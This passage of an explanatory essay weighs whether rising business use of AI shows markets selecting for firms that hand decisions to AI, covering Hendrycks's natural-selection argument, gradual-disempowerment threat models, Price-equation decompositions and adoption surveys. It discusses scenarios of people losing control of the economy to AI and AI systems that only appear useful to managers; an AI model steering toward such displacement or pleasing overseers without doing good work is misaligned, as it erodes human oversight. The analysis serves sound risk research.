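# Does business adoption of AI show that markets select for AI-reliant firms?

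## The claim that markets favor firms that hand decisions to AI

Several writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that companies that let AI systems make their decisions will outcompete those that keep people in charge, causing them to shrink or close. On this view, people could lose control of much of the economy without a machine uprising and without anyone wanting it, because each company would hand over a little more authority to keep up with its rivals. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research organization Center for AI Safety, sets out the argument at length in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023).

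Businesses have adopted AI quickly, but growing adoption doesn't by itself show that the market is already driving out firms that don't use it. Surveys usually measure whether a firm uses AI at all, while the argument is about firms that let AI make decisions, and a firm can use AI a great deal while letting it decide almost nothing.

### Using AI and letting it decide

*AI adoption* means any use of AI by a firm, however slight. *Delegation* means letting an AI system make or carry out decisions without a person approving each one. An *AI-reliant firm* is one that delegates a large share of its decisions.

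Suppose a furniture shop's clerks use a chatbot to draft replies to refund requests, but a clerk still reads each draft, decides whether to pay, and sends the reply. The shop has adopted AI without delegating any decisions to it. If the shop then lets the software read complaints, grant any refund under $200 and send the money, while a manager looks over the totals once a month, it has delegated one class of decision. It still isn't AI-reliant, because people choose the suppliers, set the prices, hire the staff and sign the lease. The shop would answer yes if asked whether it uses AI at any stage from the first chatbot onward.

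Hendrycks's (2023) TIME essay, *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, describes the same shift at the top of a company. A chief executive gives an AI assistant small jobs, such as drafting emails and suggesting purchases. The assistant does them well, so the executive gives it full control of the inbox, and later access to the bank account so that it can buy things by itself. The company adopted AI on the first day, but everything that worries Hendrycks happens after that.

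### The argument step by step

Hendrycks's paper describes a scenario that he calls fictional, speculative and "far from certain". In this scenario, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) get cheaper and more capable, and companies use them for administration, communications and software development. In time, the agents become good enough to make the strategic decisions that chief executives now make.

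Next, companies cut back on checking. At first people review the AI's output carefully, but after they find nothing to correct for months or years, the company drops the review "in the name of efficiency". Companies also give the AI looser instructions. Hendrycks imagines a company whose AI has spent a year producing targeted advertisements from detailed descriptions. Someone notices that it would be quicker to ask for a whole new campaign based on what worked before. This open-ended job requires more powers, so the company may give the AI access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems, and even the authority to hire and fire.

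The next step in the argument is about competition, and the rest depends on it. Hendrycks writes that if AI systems are highly skilled at these tasks, companies and countries that resist "will simply be outcompeted", while those that go along will gain influence. In the TIME essay, companies that hold out "don't stand a chance", and the executive hands over more power after watching more cautious businesses fall behind.

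In the final stage of the scenario, the executive's role is "largely nominal" and AI systems run the economy. Hendrycks expects the change to be hard to undo. Once companies have built these systems into power grids or financial networks, switching them off may be too disruptive for anyone to accept.

The second step holds only where checking the software's decisions costs more than the mistakes the checks prevent. Suppose a clerk's check on each refund costs the furniture shop $2 in wages and delay, the clerk catches every mistake, and a mistaken refund costs $300. If the software errs once in a thousand refunds, each check saves an average of 30 cents, and the shop gains by stopping the checks. If it errs once in fifty, each check saves an average of $6, and the shop gains by keeping them. So the pressure to remove people is strong where errors are rare or cheap, but firms do better to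 keep them where errors are frequent and expensive. The shop's calculation leaves out harm to outsiders, which is one reason these writers don't trust companies to stop handing over decisions at the right point.

Hendrycks's appeal to natural selection can also mislead readers, because the population he has in mind is AI systems. He says that these systems will differ from one another, that new versions will resemble old ones, and that some will spread faster than others, and he gives each condition its own section. Companies appear mainly as the ones that choose and copy the systems. His larger argument assumes that companies that resist will go under, but he gives that premise only a few sentences, inside the hypothetical story.

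### The evidence for the competitive step

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) write in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that companies that choose not to adopt AI would probably lose out, just as a clothing company with manual looms could not keep up with one that had industrial looms. This is reasonable enough as a point about cost, since a firm that pays several times as much as its rivals for the same cloth will have trouble staying open.

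The power loom example compares firms that have the machine with firms that don't, so at most it is evidence about adoption. The owner of a power loom still decided what to weave and what to charge for it. Evidence about delegation would require comparing two mills with identical looms, one of which also let the looms set the prices. The example also seems to conflict with the rest of the passage, which says that earlier technologies made human labor more productive and that people should regard advanced AI systems "not merely as tools, but as agents". If AI differs that much from a loom, the fate of the hand weavers is a weak guide to what happens to firms that keep people in charge of AI.

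The overview has more evidence about the pressure to drop safeguards. Ford, facing a growing share of imported cars, planned to design and build the Pinto in only 25 months, and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing rushed out a more fuel-efficient aircraft to match Airbus, and two crashes killed 346 people. At Bhopal, a Union Carbide subsidiary neglected maintenance and staff training before the 1984 gas leak. These cases are decent evidence that competition makes companies cut corners, but much weaker evidence that the companies that do so then win. A jury found Ford liable for deaths in the Pinto, and the Bhopal plant cut its costs because its profitability was already falling.

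Hendrycks and colleagues use a better example, the recommendation algorithm, to explain how selection works on technologies. A social media platform lets software choose what each user sees next without anyone approving each choice, so this is full delegation. The overview claims that the market selects against platforms that refuse to use addictive algorithms, which lose influence or lose outright to platforms that use them. However, the passage gives no growth figures for any platform, and it attributes the winners' success to addictiveness, which a platform could avoid while still letting an algorithm choose the whole feed.

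The nearest thing to an empirical marker in Hendrycks's own paper is a caption that reads "Automation is an indicator of natural selection favoring AIs over humans." It accompanies a comparison of people and AI systems as workers. In that context, the caption is close to true by definition, because whenever software takes over a task, software has spread and a person has lost some work. It doesn't show how the companies fare. A bank that automates its call center may gain customers, lose them, or keep the same ones, and the caption would apply in all three cases.

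Hendrycks's account of web browsers illustrates the difference, though he tells it for another purpose. Google's Chrome beat Microsoft's Internet Explorer so thoroughly that Microsoft issued the last version of Explorer in 2022. Microsoft survived the loss of its product and put its effort into Edge, a browser built on the same underlying technology as Chrome. Delegation to AI could spread the same way, with every firm copying its rivals until all are AI-reliant and none failing for lack of it. The overview's own story of an "autonomous economy" is roughly similar, with companies automating because they see rivals automate whole departments and fear for their business.

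In the TIME essay, Hendrycks reports that total corporate investment in AI rose more than sevenfold, from $12.7 billion in 2015 to $93.5 billion in 2021. He uses the figures to show that AI is big business and that the race for it works against safety measures, and they are adequate for that purpose. But they don't show what the investing companies let AI decide, or what happened to companies that spent less. Heavy spending is also as consistent with a bad investment as with a good one.

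*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) states the competitive claim most precisely. The paper argues that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in each, without a sudden seizure of power. It predicts that firms will face intense pressure "to adopt and delegate authority" to AI systems, and that companies that keep strict human oversight would probably end up at a serious disadvantage, perhaps even becoming uncompetitive. Unlike the loom comparison, this claim compares firms that oversee AI with firms that cede control to it, and both kinds may use AI heavily.

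The cited support is two business books, by Agrawal and colleagues (2022) and by McAfee and Brynjolfsson (2017). They are cited for a prediction that AI will come to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and resource allocation. The next sentence, about firms with strict oversight falling behind, has no citation. Both books were published before companies had experience with the language models of 2023 and later.

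Kulveit and colleagues add reasons why the pressure might be strong. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train, and they expect this to draw investors toward businesses that depend less on people. This would be a form of selection, since firms that raise capital easily can grow faster than firms that can't. Employers also owe minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and payroll taxes on human workers, and almost none of that on software. And if people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they have less reason to train for it, so skilled workers become scarcer before the AI is ready. These arguments about incentives are plausible, but they are not evidence of what has happened to companies.

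The same paper says that businesses have so far handed only a "small amount of choices" to algorithms, for product recommendation, trading and logistics, and that individual people still guide most economic activity. If AI-reliant firms were rare in 2025, the market had had little chance to favor them, so a lack of evidence for selection is only weak evidence against a forecast about more capable systems. Their rarity would also mean that the rapid spread of AI use up to that date cannot have been what the forecast describes.

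### The company with an AI chief executive

In a Future of Life Institute podcast about his paper, Hendrycks said that AI chief executives were not "terribly implausible" and mentioned a press release from NetDragon Websoft, a large Chinese video game company that appeared to have appointed one. The host asked whether that was more of a gimmick. Hendrycks agreed that it was, "currently", and added that NetDragon was still a sizable company and that he knew of no rule that only humans can control companies.

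NetDragon named Tang Yu, a computer-generated human figure, as its rotating chief executive. Cheng (2022), in *AI-powered 'boss', staff getting along thanks to HK-listed firm*, a report for China Daily, describes the work three months into the job. Tang Yu filled in paperwork, and when its data showed that an employee was working long hours or performing less well, it spoke to the employee and sent a report to their manager. Its AI team had dealt with more than 300,000 pending items, issued nearly 500,000 reminders and warnings, and completed around 1,300 internal rewards and demerits. The team also managed 90 percent of the company's leave request reviews. Yu Le, the head of the program, told the paper that Tang Yu would need to gather data for a long time before it could learn and decide independently.

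In a later announcement marking a prize for China's best virtual employee, NetDragon (2024) calls Tang Yu an "AI analyst". It lists document approvals, project tracking, staff evaluations and training among the AI team's duties and repeats the two large totals from 2022 almost unchanged.

NetDragon may have delegated some real decisions. Software is deciding when thousands of people take their holidays if nobody countersigns the leave requests, though Cheng doesn't report whether anyone does so. But this is the kind of clerical work that human resources software already did in part, and the title of chief executive badly exaggerates it. Neither account includes a sales figure or a comparison with another games company, so even if the delegation is real, they don't show that the appointment helped NetDragon compete.

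### Works that use adoption and productivity figures

Neither Hendrycks nor Kulveit and colleagues cite a survey of AI adoption, a workplace study of productivity or a measurement of how much firms delegate when they claim that markets favor firms that hand decisions to AI. The two editions of a large expert review of AI risks contain such figures, as does an article by a consultancy.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers adoption and productivity in its chapter on the labor market, where its conclusions concern jobs and wages. For instance, the share of American workers using general-purpose AI rose from 30 percent in December 2024 to 46 percent by mid-2025. The chapter also says that as AI gets cheaper to run, "competitive pressures to automate human workers could intensify", which is a forecast about AI replacing workers.

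The report discusses competition between deployers in a separate chapter, on loss of control. According to that chapter, decisions about where to use AI depend partly on "the expectation that early adoption confers a lasting advantage", and companies may feel pressed to spend less on safeguards, such as limits on a system's permissions. This claim is narrower than Hendrycks's and easier to defend, because an expected advantage can influence a board of directors whether or not it exists. The report doesn't use its adoption figures to show that early adopters gain such an advantage.

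The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), links productivity to adoption more directly. It says that if general-purpose AI systems can boost productivity, "there will be economic pressure to adopt them quickly". It also gives reasons that may slow adoption. Earlier automation technologies took decades to spread through the economy, and one study estimated that businesses could save money by automating only 23 percent of the visual tasks that computer vision could in principle take over. The report concludes that the pace of change in the labor market is hard to predict, and it draws no conclusion about which firms survive.

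That edition does describe a market in which success leads to more success, but it is the market for AI models. Large developers spread their costs over more customers and learn from more user data, which makes it hard for newcomers to catch up. A firm can make large profits from selling AI while people make its decisions, so the dominance of a few developers is poor evidence that handing decisions to AI is profitable. The report says there has been "particularly limited study" of the route that Hendrycks and Kulveit describe, in which people give up control without AI systems actively undermining it.

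The consultancy BCG makes the strongest version of this claim in an article about companies with no human employees. It imagines an insurer run entirely by AI agents that charges half the usual premium and settles claims within minutes. In this scenario, an established rival's share price falls within hours of the insurer's arrival. BCG argues that such firms would have "an edge over traditional firms on several dimensions", namely cost, customer experience and the ability to adapt. It also says that no true AI-only firm exists yet.

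The edge is a projection that BCG bases on trends in what goes into such firms. Venture capitalists put about $116 billion into AI companies in the first half of 2025, more than in the whole of 2024. The cost of using AI models falls roughly tenfold a year. BCG says the length of time for which leading models could work autonomously rose from just over an hour in May 2025 to more than 30 hours that September. The last figure overstates the trend because it measures how long one new model could stay focused on a task, not how often it gets a 30-hour task right. About half of a group of startups that BCG examined present their products as replacements for particular job roles, but that is evidence only of how they sell them. BCG's closest evidence of an outcome is that some insurers built around AI report processing claims more than fifty times faster, but these figures are self-reported and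 don't show that the insurers won customers from rivals.

BCG draws an inference from its investment figures much like the one in Hendrycks's TIME essay. It says there are "enormous competitive incentives to make these firms a reality" because many of the most valuable companies have staked their fortunes on the broad adoption of AI agents. This shows that powerful sellers want the outcome, but it is less clear whether buyers will, and BCG's own article gives some reasons for doubt. No country recognizes an AI system as a legal person that could sign contracts or take on a director's duties. A new insurer without people might struggle to convince anyone that it will pay claims, and BCG suggests that established companies could earn money by acting as its guarantor.

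## What selection among firms is and how data could show it

The share of companies' decisions made by AI could rise from 25 percent this year to 40 percent next year for two reasons. In *selection among firms*, delegation spreads because firms that delegate more to AI grow, survive or enter the market more than other firms do. In *within-firm change*, it spreads because existing firms hand over more decisions, which can happen even if every firm keeps the same customers. Hendrycks is predicting selection when he warns that companies that resist will lose to those that don't.

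### Lewontin's conditions

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection, which the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich quote in *The Selfish Machine?*, their criticism of Hendrycks. Individuals must differ in their traits, those with different traits must survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring must resemble their parents, so that the children of successful individuals tend to succeed too.

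Two hypothetical parcel companies, Ash and Birch, serve the same city. They differ in the relevant trait if Ash lets software make far more decisions than Birch does about routes, prices and refunds. They meet the condition on survival if the company that delegates more also grows faster or is less likely to close. Inheritance is harder to apply, because most companies don't descend from other companies. Hendrycks requires only *retention*, meaning that later versions resemble earlier ones, and points out that this doesn't require reproduction. Ash next year is a later version of Ash this year, so it meets this condition if it keeps delegating more than Birch.

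Differences between firms have to last for the market to select on them, as Holm (2014) explains in *The significance of structural transformation to productivity growth*. If a firm's productivity jumped around at random, its productivity at the start of a period would not predict its performance during the rest, and the market would have nothing stable to reward. Economists have found large and lasting gaps in productivity between firms. Gaps in how much firms delegate to AI may be shorter-lived, since a company can start using an AI agent within weeks and its rival can buy the same one a month later.

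### Splitting the change in two

In 1970, the population geneticist George Price published an equation for how the average of any trait changes in a population. It doesn't mention genes, so economists can apply it to firms, as Holm does with Danish data from 1992 to 2010. For delegation it reads:

change in average z = Σ (change in sᵢ) × (zᵢ − average z) + Σ (new sᵢ) × (change in zᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the percentage of decisions that firm i delegates at the start, sᵢ is its market share, and Σ means the sum over all firms. The average weights each firm by its market share. The first sum is selection, and it is positive when firms that delegate more than average gain market share. The second sum is within-firm change.

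Suppose that Ash and Birch start with half the market each and that both delegate more a year later:

| | Ash | Birch | Market average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market share at the start | 50% | 50% | |
| Market share a year later | 52% | 48% | |
| Decisions delegated at the start | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Decisions delegated a year later | 50% | 30% | 40.4% |

Average delegation has risen by 15.4 points. Ash gained 2 percent of the market and began 15 points above the average, which adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.3 points. Birch lost 2 percent and began 15 points below, which adds another 0.3, because the average rises when a firm that delegates little shrinks. Selection therefore accounts for 0.6 points. Change within firms accounts for the other 14.8, with 5.2 from Ash (its 10-point increase times its new share of 52 percent) and 9.6 from Birch (its 20-point increase times 48 percent).

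The customers who switched explain only about 4% of the rise in delegation in the city. A reporter could still truthfully write that the heavier user of AI had won customers and that delegation had risen by more than half.

Small effects can add up over time. After a year, Ash is 1.083 times as large as Birch. If that ratio grew by the same factor every year and neither firm changed how much it delegated, Ash would need about 27 years to reach 90 percent of the market. Average delegation would then be 37 percent, which is less than the two firms reached in one year by changing their own practices.

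*Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit* (Melitz and Polanec, 2015) compares the main ways economists make this split. One method weights each firm's own change by its old market share instead of its new one, and puts what is left over into a separate "cross" term. For Ash and Birch, it gives 15 points of within-firm change, 0.6 of selection and −0.2 of cross term, which is negative because the firm that shrank also raised its delegation more. Another method measures whether bigger firms have more of the trait in each year, without following individual firms. It gives 15 points of within-firm change and 0.4 of selection.

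The choice of method hardly matters in this example, but it mattered a lot in Slovenia, where manufacturing productivity rose by 40 to 50 percent between 1995 and 2000. Under Melitz and Polanec's method, shifts of market share among surviving firms contributed two to three times as much to that growth as under the two standard methods. A study may therefore report little selection partly because of the formula it uses.

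### Firms that enter and firms that close

The equation above covers only firms that exist in both years. Melitz and Polanec add firms that open, which they compare with the surviving firms in the later year, and firms that close, which they compare with the survivors in the earlier year. Suppose a third company, Cedar, opens during the year, delegates 90 percent of its decisions and takes a tenth of the market, while Ash and Birch divide the rest in the same proportion as before. The survivors' average in the later year is 40.4 percent, so Cedar's entry contributes 0.1 × (90 − 40.4), or about 5 points. Their average in the earlier year was 25 percent, so the closure of a company that held a tenth of the market and delegated nothing would contribute 0.1 × (25 − 0) = 2.5 points. BCG's imaginary insurer without employees would appear in the data as an entrant, and any rivals it drove out of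 business as exits.

Comparing a new company with survivors in the same year is important when a trait is spreading fast. Suppose that Cedar enters the market delegating 35 percent of its decisions. The surviving companies now average 40.4 percent, so Cedar's arrival lowers the average by about half a point. One standard method would instead compare Cedar with last year's average of 25 percent and conclude that it had raised delegation by a point. In Slovenia, the biases in measuring entry and exit reached 10 percentage points of productivity growth over five years.

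### What the numbers can hide

Even a correct split can count changes as selection that don't come from competition between firms. Software companies probably delegate more decisions to AI than builders do. If people spend more on software and less on extensions to their houses, average delegation across the economy rises, and this rise is counted as selection even though software companies don't compete with builders. Holm therefore separates movement between industries from movement between firms in the same industry. In Denmark, the standard method had understated selection because workers were moving from factories with high output per worker to services with lower output per worker. With AI, the same method could easily overstate selection.

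The results also depend on how a study measures firm size. Many studies use employment, partly because it is hard to say which firms sell in the same market. But if Ash replaces half its dispatchers with software and wins customers from Birch, its share of employment may fall while its share of sales rises. A study that measured size by employment could then count Ash as losing to Birch. Sales are the better measure for AI, even though they are harder to assign to a market. Holm himself concludes that the usual method is better for tracking how workers move between firms than for showing how firms take each other's customers.

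The equation also doesn't show what caused a firm to grow. If Ash grew because it had newer vans, and spent some of the extra income on AI, the selection term would be the same as if AI had caused the growth. Such *prior differences*, ways in which adopters already differed from other firms, are the main difficulty in comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't.

### Competitive pressure without selection

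A defender of the risk argument can accept that selection supplied only 0.6 of the 15.4 points and still argue that this small share doesn't matter. Perhaps Birch tripled its delegation because its managers saw Ash gaining customers and feared losing more. If so, competition also caused Birch's 9.6 points, although the equation counts them as within-firm change. The people at Birch have lost control over the same decisions they would have lost if Ash had driven the company out of business and taken over its routes.

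*Competitive pressure*, the expectation of losing business to rivals, can thus make firms change before any of them shrinks. Hendrycks's scenario includes this pressure, since he expects corporations with less capable AI designs to copy more capable ones. Economists who study productivity make a similar distinction. Carreira and Teixeira (2011) cite evidence that new firms raise an industry's productivity directly, by being more productive than older firms, and indirectly, by increasing the pressure on older firms.

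The reply is a good one, so a small selection term wouldn't refute the worry about people losing control. But the reply changes the claim from "companies that hold out will fail" to "companies believe that they will fail if they hold out", and that belief could be false. If companies that keep people in charge stay profitable for years, some managers will presumably notice, and the pressure should weaken. So even the version of the claim that relies on fear probably depends on some holdouts losing.

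It also requires that firms delegate out of fear, but they could be following fashion. Managers may hand decisions to AI because consultants recommend it, because it appeals to investors, or because other firms seem to be doing it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for leaving out this social influence. He argues that the adoption of an innovation depends less on the objective facts than on how people interpret it. His example of a self-fulfilling belief is a bank run, in which customers who wrongly think the bank is failing withdraw their money and cause it to fail. If enough parcel companies believe that delegation is the future, software firms may stop making tools for human dispatchers, and companies that wanted to keep their dispatchers will have trouble doing so.

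Jedlička's argument is theoretical and supplies no data on firms, but data could help show whether companies delegate decisions to AI because of competitive pressure or because it is fashionable. A water company with a local monopoly has no rivals to fear. If it delegates as much as a parcel company with similar tasks and costs, and at the same time, fear of rivals is a poor explanation for either company's behavior. A company under pressure should delegate more after a rival cuts its prices or wins one of its contracts, while a company following fashion should respond to magazine covers and to what companies in other industries are doing. The company under pressure should also start with decisions where rivals have an advantage, such as routing, and the one following fashion with decisions that look good in an annual report.

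What managers do after a disappointing year is more informative than the reasons they give for using AI, since those following fashion can also say they have to keep up with competitors. A company that delegates decisions to AI in order to compete has a reason to take them back when the software loses money, while one that follows fashion may keep the software until the fashion changes. This matters for the risk argument because Hendrycks and Kulveit expect the handover to be hard to reverse, but a handover driven by fashion could be reversed when the fashion passes.

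### How strongly markets select

Economists debated whether competition weeds out badly run firms long before businesses used AI. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian pointed out that managers can't know in advance which choice will be most profitable. Firms that make a profit survive, whether through foresight or luck. Other firms then copy what they can see successful firms doing, without knowing which practices led to the success.

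Milton Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, argued that firms whose behavior doesn't maximize profit will lose resources, whatever their managers think they are doing, so economists may treat the firms that remain as if they maximized profit. Sidney Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, objected that this holds only under conditions Friedman hadn't established. If a firm makes the right decision by accident one year and a different one the next, its growth doesn't spread the right decision. Selection also requires profitable firms to use their profits to expand, which they may not do.

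Like Friedman, Hendrycks goes straight from the claim that delegation is profitable to the claim that firms that delegate will take over, so Winter's objections apply to his argument too. If Alchian is right about imitation, anyone reading the data could also be misled, because Birch may copy Ash's AI when Ash owes its success to its vans.

Measured selection is modest on the whole but varies a great deal. In most of the studies that Holm reviews, the movement of resources towards more productive firms contributes little to productivity growth. One exception is a 1998 study of American manufacturing, in which Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan attributed 85 percent of the growth in labor productivity between 1977 and 1982 to selection when they measured size by hours worked. But they generally found very little selection over ten-year periods or when they measured size by sales. In Canadian manufacturing,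 Baldwin and Gu found that selection dominated from 1973 to 1979 and was negligible from 1979 to 1997.

Melitz and Polanec, by contrast, write that studies of many countries and industries have consistently found changes in the mix of firms to be an important source of productivity growth. The findings differ partly because their "mix" includes entry and exit, while the small numbers in Holm's review mainly measure shifts among firms that stay open. If selection happens mostly through entry, studies that follow a fixed set of established companies could miss most of the selection that AI causes.

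Selection may also matter more in recessions, when weak firms close. An older review by Richard Caves, which Holm cites, found this, and Holm's Danish results tentatively support it. Evidence from an expansion alone therefore can't rule out that a company could keep expensive human dispatchers through several good years and then fail because of them in the first bad one.

Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2005), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, began from considerable evidence that more productive businesses displace less productive ones, and asked whether productivity is the trait that markets select for. Economists usually measure productivity in money, because they rarely know what each producer charges. If a bakery learns to bake twice as many loaves an hour and halves its price, its productivity doubles in loaves per hour but stays the same in dollars per hour.

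Foster and colleagues (2008) studied industries where they could observe prices and quantities separately. They found that producers with high physical productivity tended to charge lower prices. Earlier studies had therefore mixed up two things that help a firm survive, efficient production and strong demand, and had understated the effect of each. The market selects for profitability, and efficiency is only one way for a firm to be profitable. An AI-reliant parcel company could have the lowest costs in the city and still lose to a competitor that customers prefer because a person answers the phone.

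Holm describes a study in which Bottazzi and colleagues (2010) found a fairly large selection effect when they measured firm size by employment and a very weak one when they measured it by sales. They had no data on entry and exit. Holm also cites them for the point that managers of a highly productive firm may have aims other than growth. For example, a family that owns a parcel company and doubles its profits with AI may pay itself more instead of expanding the company.

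This evidence makes it unlikely that an ordinary cost advantage will let a firm take over its market within a few years, but it is weaker evidence about much larger ones. If an AI-reliant company could charge half what its rivals charge, as in BCG's scenario, the modest effects that economists have measured for ordinary productivity gaps would be a poor guide.

### Whether firms can copy themselves

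Selection among firms might also achieve little because firms can't reproduce well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, makes this argument in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007). He accepts that incompetent companies go bust, which makes the ones we see more competent on average. But he compares this to seeing more long-lived stars than short-lived ones. New stars don't inherit long lives from old stars, so lifespans don't increase over generations.

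Yudkowsky argues that evolution needs very accurate copying over many generations to produce complex adaptations. DNA miscopies about one letter in a hundred million each generation, and even so a gene with a 3 percent advantage takes 768 generations to spread. Companies have had only a few generations, and a company that spins off a division can't give it a copy of its chief executive. He concludes that human intelligence produces nearly all of a company's complexity and that bankruptcy adds only a little.

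In the comments, one reader said that a single round of selection can have dramatic results without creating anything new, as when a variant that was rare at first outgrows the rest. Another said that companies copy each other's successful ideas without any reproduction. A third doubted this, noting how few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control after its advocates had promoted it for half a century.

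The reply about a single round seems enough to defend the claim about delegation. The claim requires only that companies already delegating a lot grow faster than those that don't, not that markets produce a new kind of company over hundreds of generations. Yudkowsky's argument gives no reason why companies that delegate a lot couldn't grow faster.

In a related argument, the essayist Gwern Branwen writes in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that companies vary and undergo selection but can't replicate. A new division may have none of its parent's strengths, and a successful company often loses its own as it grows. Large differences in efficiency therefore persist for a long time. If companies evolved, he writes, the best-run company of fifty years ago would have filled every industry with its descendants by now.

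Branwen also explains why a bankruptcy reveals little about which of a company's decisions were bad. A company makes millions of decisions over many years, and the only result is whether it stays solvent. If it fails, the cause could have been the wrong accountant, the wrong city or a war on another continent. For the same reason, the failure of one AI-reliant firm, or of one that refused to delegate to AI, is almost no evidence about the effect of delegation. Only a comparison of many similar firms can separate that effect from other causes.

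The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel accepts Branwen's account of today's companies but argues in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) that AI would change the situation. Companies can't replicate now because they consist of people, but anyone with enough computing power can copy software, so a company with AI workers could copy a whole team that had worked well and put it on a thousand projects. Copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive could replace the company's 30,000 middle managers. Patel thinks that such firms would "be selected-for at unprecedented speed", though he says he is only 25 percent sure that his essay roughly describes how they would work. His prediction concerns AI that can do basically anything a person can, so data on present-day companies can't test it.

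The copying Patel describes helps selection among firms by making a company resemble its earlier self more closely, but if rivals can rent the same AI, it also weakens selection by making companies resemble each other. Suppose Birch starts by delegating 38 percent of its decisions instead of 10 percent. If Ash again gains 2 percent of the market, selection raises the average by 0.04 points instead of 0.6. Patel answers that companies will protect what their AI has learned. General Motors could hire or copy engineers as good as Tesla's, he writes, but without theft it couldn't get Tesla's self-driving model or the data behind it. So the case for strong selection depends on whether the best AI for running a company stays private or any rival can buy it.

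### Cowen's demand for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen quoted Patel's essay on his blog under the title *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), but he had been much less impressed by Hendrycks. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), Cowen complained that Hendrycks had put the chance of doom above 80 percent based on verbal arguments. He wrote that evolutionary biology and economics both have many formal models, so Hendrycks should build one.

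Cowen said such a model should include two things. First, people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least early on, and most people don't look for ruthlessness in an assistant. Second, people can give AI systems incentives through contracts, as they do with each other. In the standard textbook case, a farmer who pays a fixed rent and keeps the whole harvest works as hard as if he owned the land. Cowen suggests that contracts might work equally well with an AI that doesn't mind risk, and fairly well with one that does.

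Hendrycks partly answers the first point in his paper, where he writes that a product may spread because it is useful or because it only *appears* useful. If a manager can't tell a good pricing decision from a plausible one, an AI that pleases the manager may spread through the industry without being any good. The second point is also incomplete. A farmer works hard because he wants the harvest, but it isn't clear what an AI system would want to keep.

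Cowen is still right about the model. Whether markets favor delegation depends on several quantities, including the cost of checking a decision, the rate of mistakes, customers' preferences and the share of profit that firms reinvest. Without a model, one can assume that all of these favor delegation. They can easily conflict, as with the furniture shop's refunds, where the right choice depended on how often the software made mistakes.

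### Domesticated AI

Boudry and Friederich grant that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions. They object that the conditions are minimal, and that Hendrycks gets his frightening conclusion from a narrower idea, *blind* selection, in which nobody chooses the winners. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, but breeders decide which ones reproduce, and most breeds have become meek and friendly. Developers and customers decide which AI systems spread, so Boudry and Friederich see no reason to expect selfish ones by default. Hendrycks sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. They agree with him about the theory but answer that the distinction matters greatly for which traits emerge.

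They then consider whether competition between companies would undermine this reassuring conclusion. They note that air travel and nuclear power both became much safer in competitive industries, and that the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped to bankrupt Pan Am. The airline example supports their argument fairly well because passengers hear about crashes and care about them, although they give regulation some of the credit for the improvement. Nuclear power supports it less well, since politics seems to have done more than competition to make the industry safe. Boudry's own popular summary, *The Selfish Machine* (2025), attributes much of the industry's safety to public fear of radiation and describes the resulting rules as draconian.

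The authors also say that AI may be harder to control than reactors because it has far more uses and its designers understand much less of how it works. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves and competed without human supervision would be very dangerous.

Their brief point about inheritance is the most relevant to the claim about firms. Companies borrow ideas from their competitors all the time, and the more they do, the less of the change natural selection explains. In the Price equation, change that comes from borrowing is counted in the within-firm term instead of the selection term.

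Otherwise, their criticism doesn't undermine the claim about firms, because it concerns the character of AI systems, not what happens to companies that rely on them. If anything, it supports the claim. A manager has more reason to hand the accounts to obedient software than to software that might cheat, so well-domesticated AI would make delegation more attractive and more profitable. People could lose control of many decisions even if the systems never resisted an order.

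### Three tests

Three things must be true for the market to be selecting for AI-reliant firms. Each calls for different data.

1. **Firms differ lastingly in how much they delegate.** Showing this takes repeated measurements of delegation, and not only of AI use, at the same companies. If heavy delegators and light delegators change places every year, or if everyone delegates about the same amount, the market has nothing to select.

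2. **Delegation itself raises profit.** The ideal comparison is between similar companies with the same AI, where one lets the software decide and the other has people approve its decisions. A study of workers who finish their tasks faster with AI doesn't settle this, because the workers may still be making the decisions, and because the profit depends on the cost of the software, the price of its mistakes and what customers are willing to pay.

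3. **The extra profit turns into growth at rivals' expense, or into rivals' exit.** A company that uses its profits to expand may do so in a growing market where its rivals expand too. Evidence of *business stealing*, meaning growth that comes out of rivals' sales, has to include the rivals, and it has to include the ones that closed.

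## Surveys of how many firms use AI and what they report

Surveys since late 2025 put the share of firms that use AI between 18 percent and almost 90 percent. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which produced the low figure. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports 69 percent from a survey of executives in four countries. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly nine in ten respondents to a survey by the consultancy McKinsey work for organizations that use AI regularly. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of finance executives at American companies, mostly about what the companies spend on AI and what they get for it.

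| Survey | When | Who answered | What counts as using AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census survey, Bonney and colleagues | Nov 2025–Feb 2026 | About 117,000 US employers | Use in any business function | 18% of firms; 32% weighted by employment |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | Nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Any technology on a list, from text generation to robotics | 69% of firms |
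| Baslandze and colleagues | Around the end of 2025 | 734 US finance executives | Any spending on AI in the past year | About 58% |
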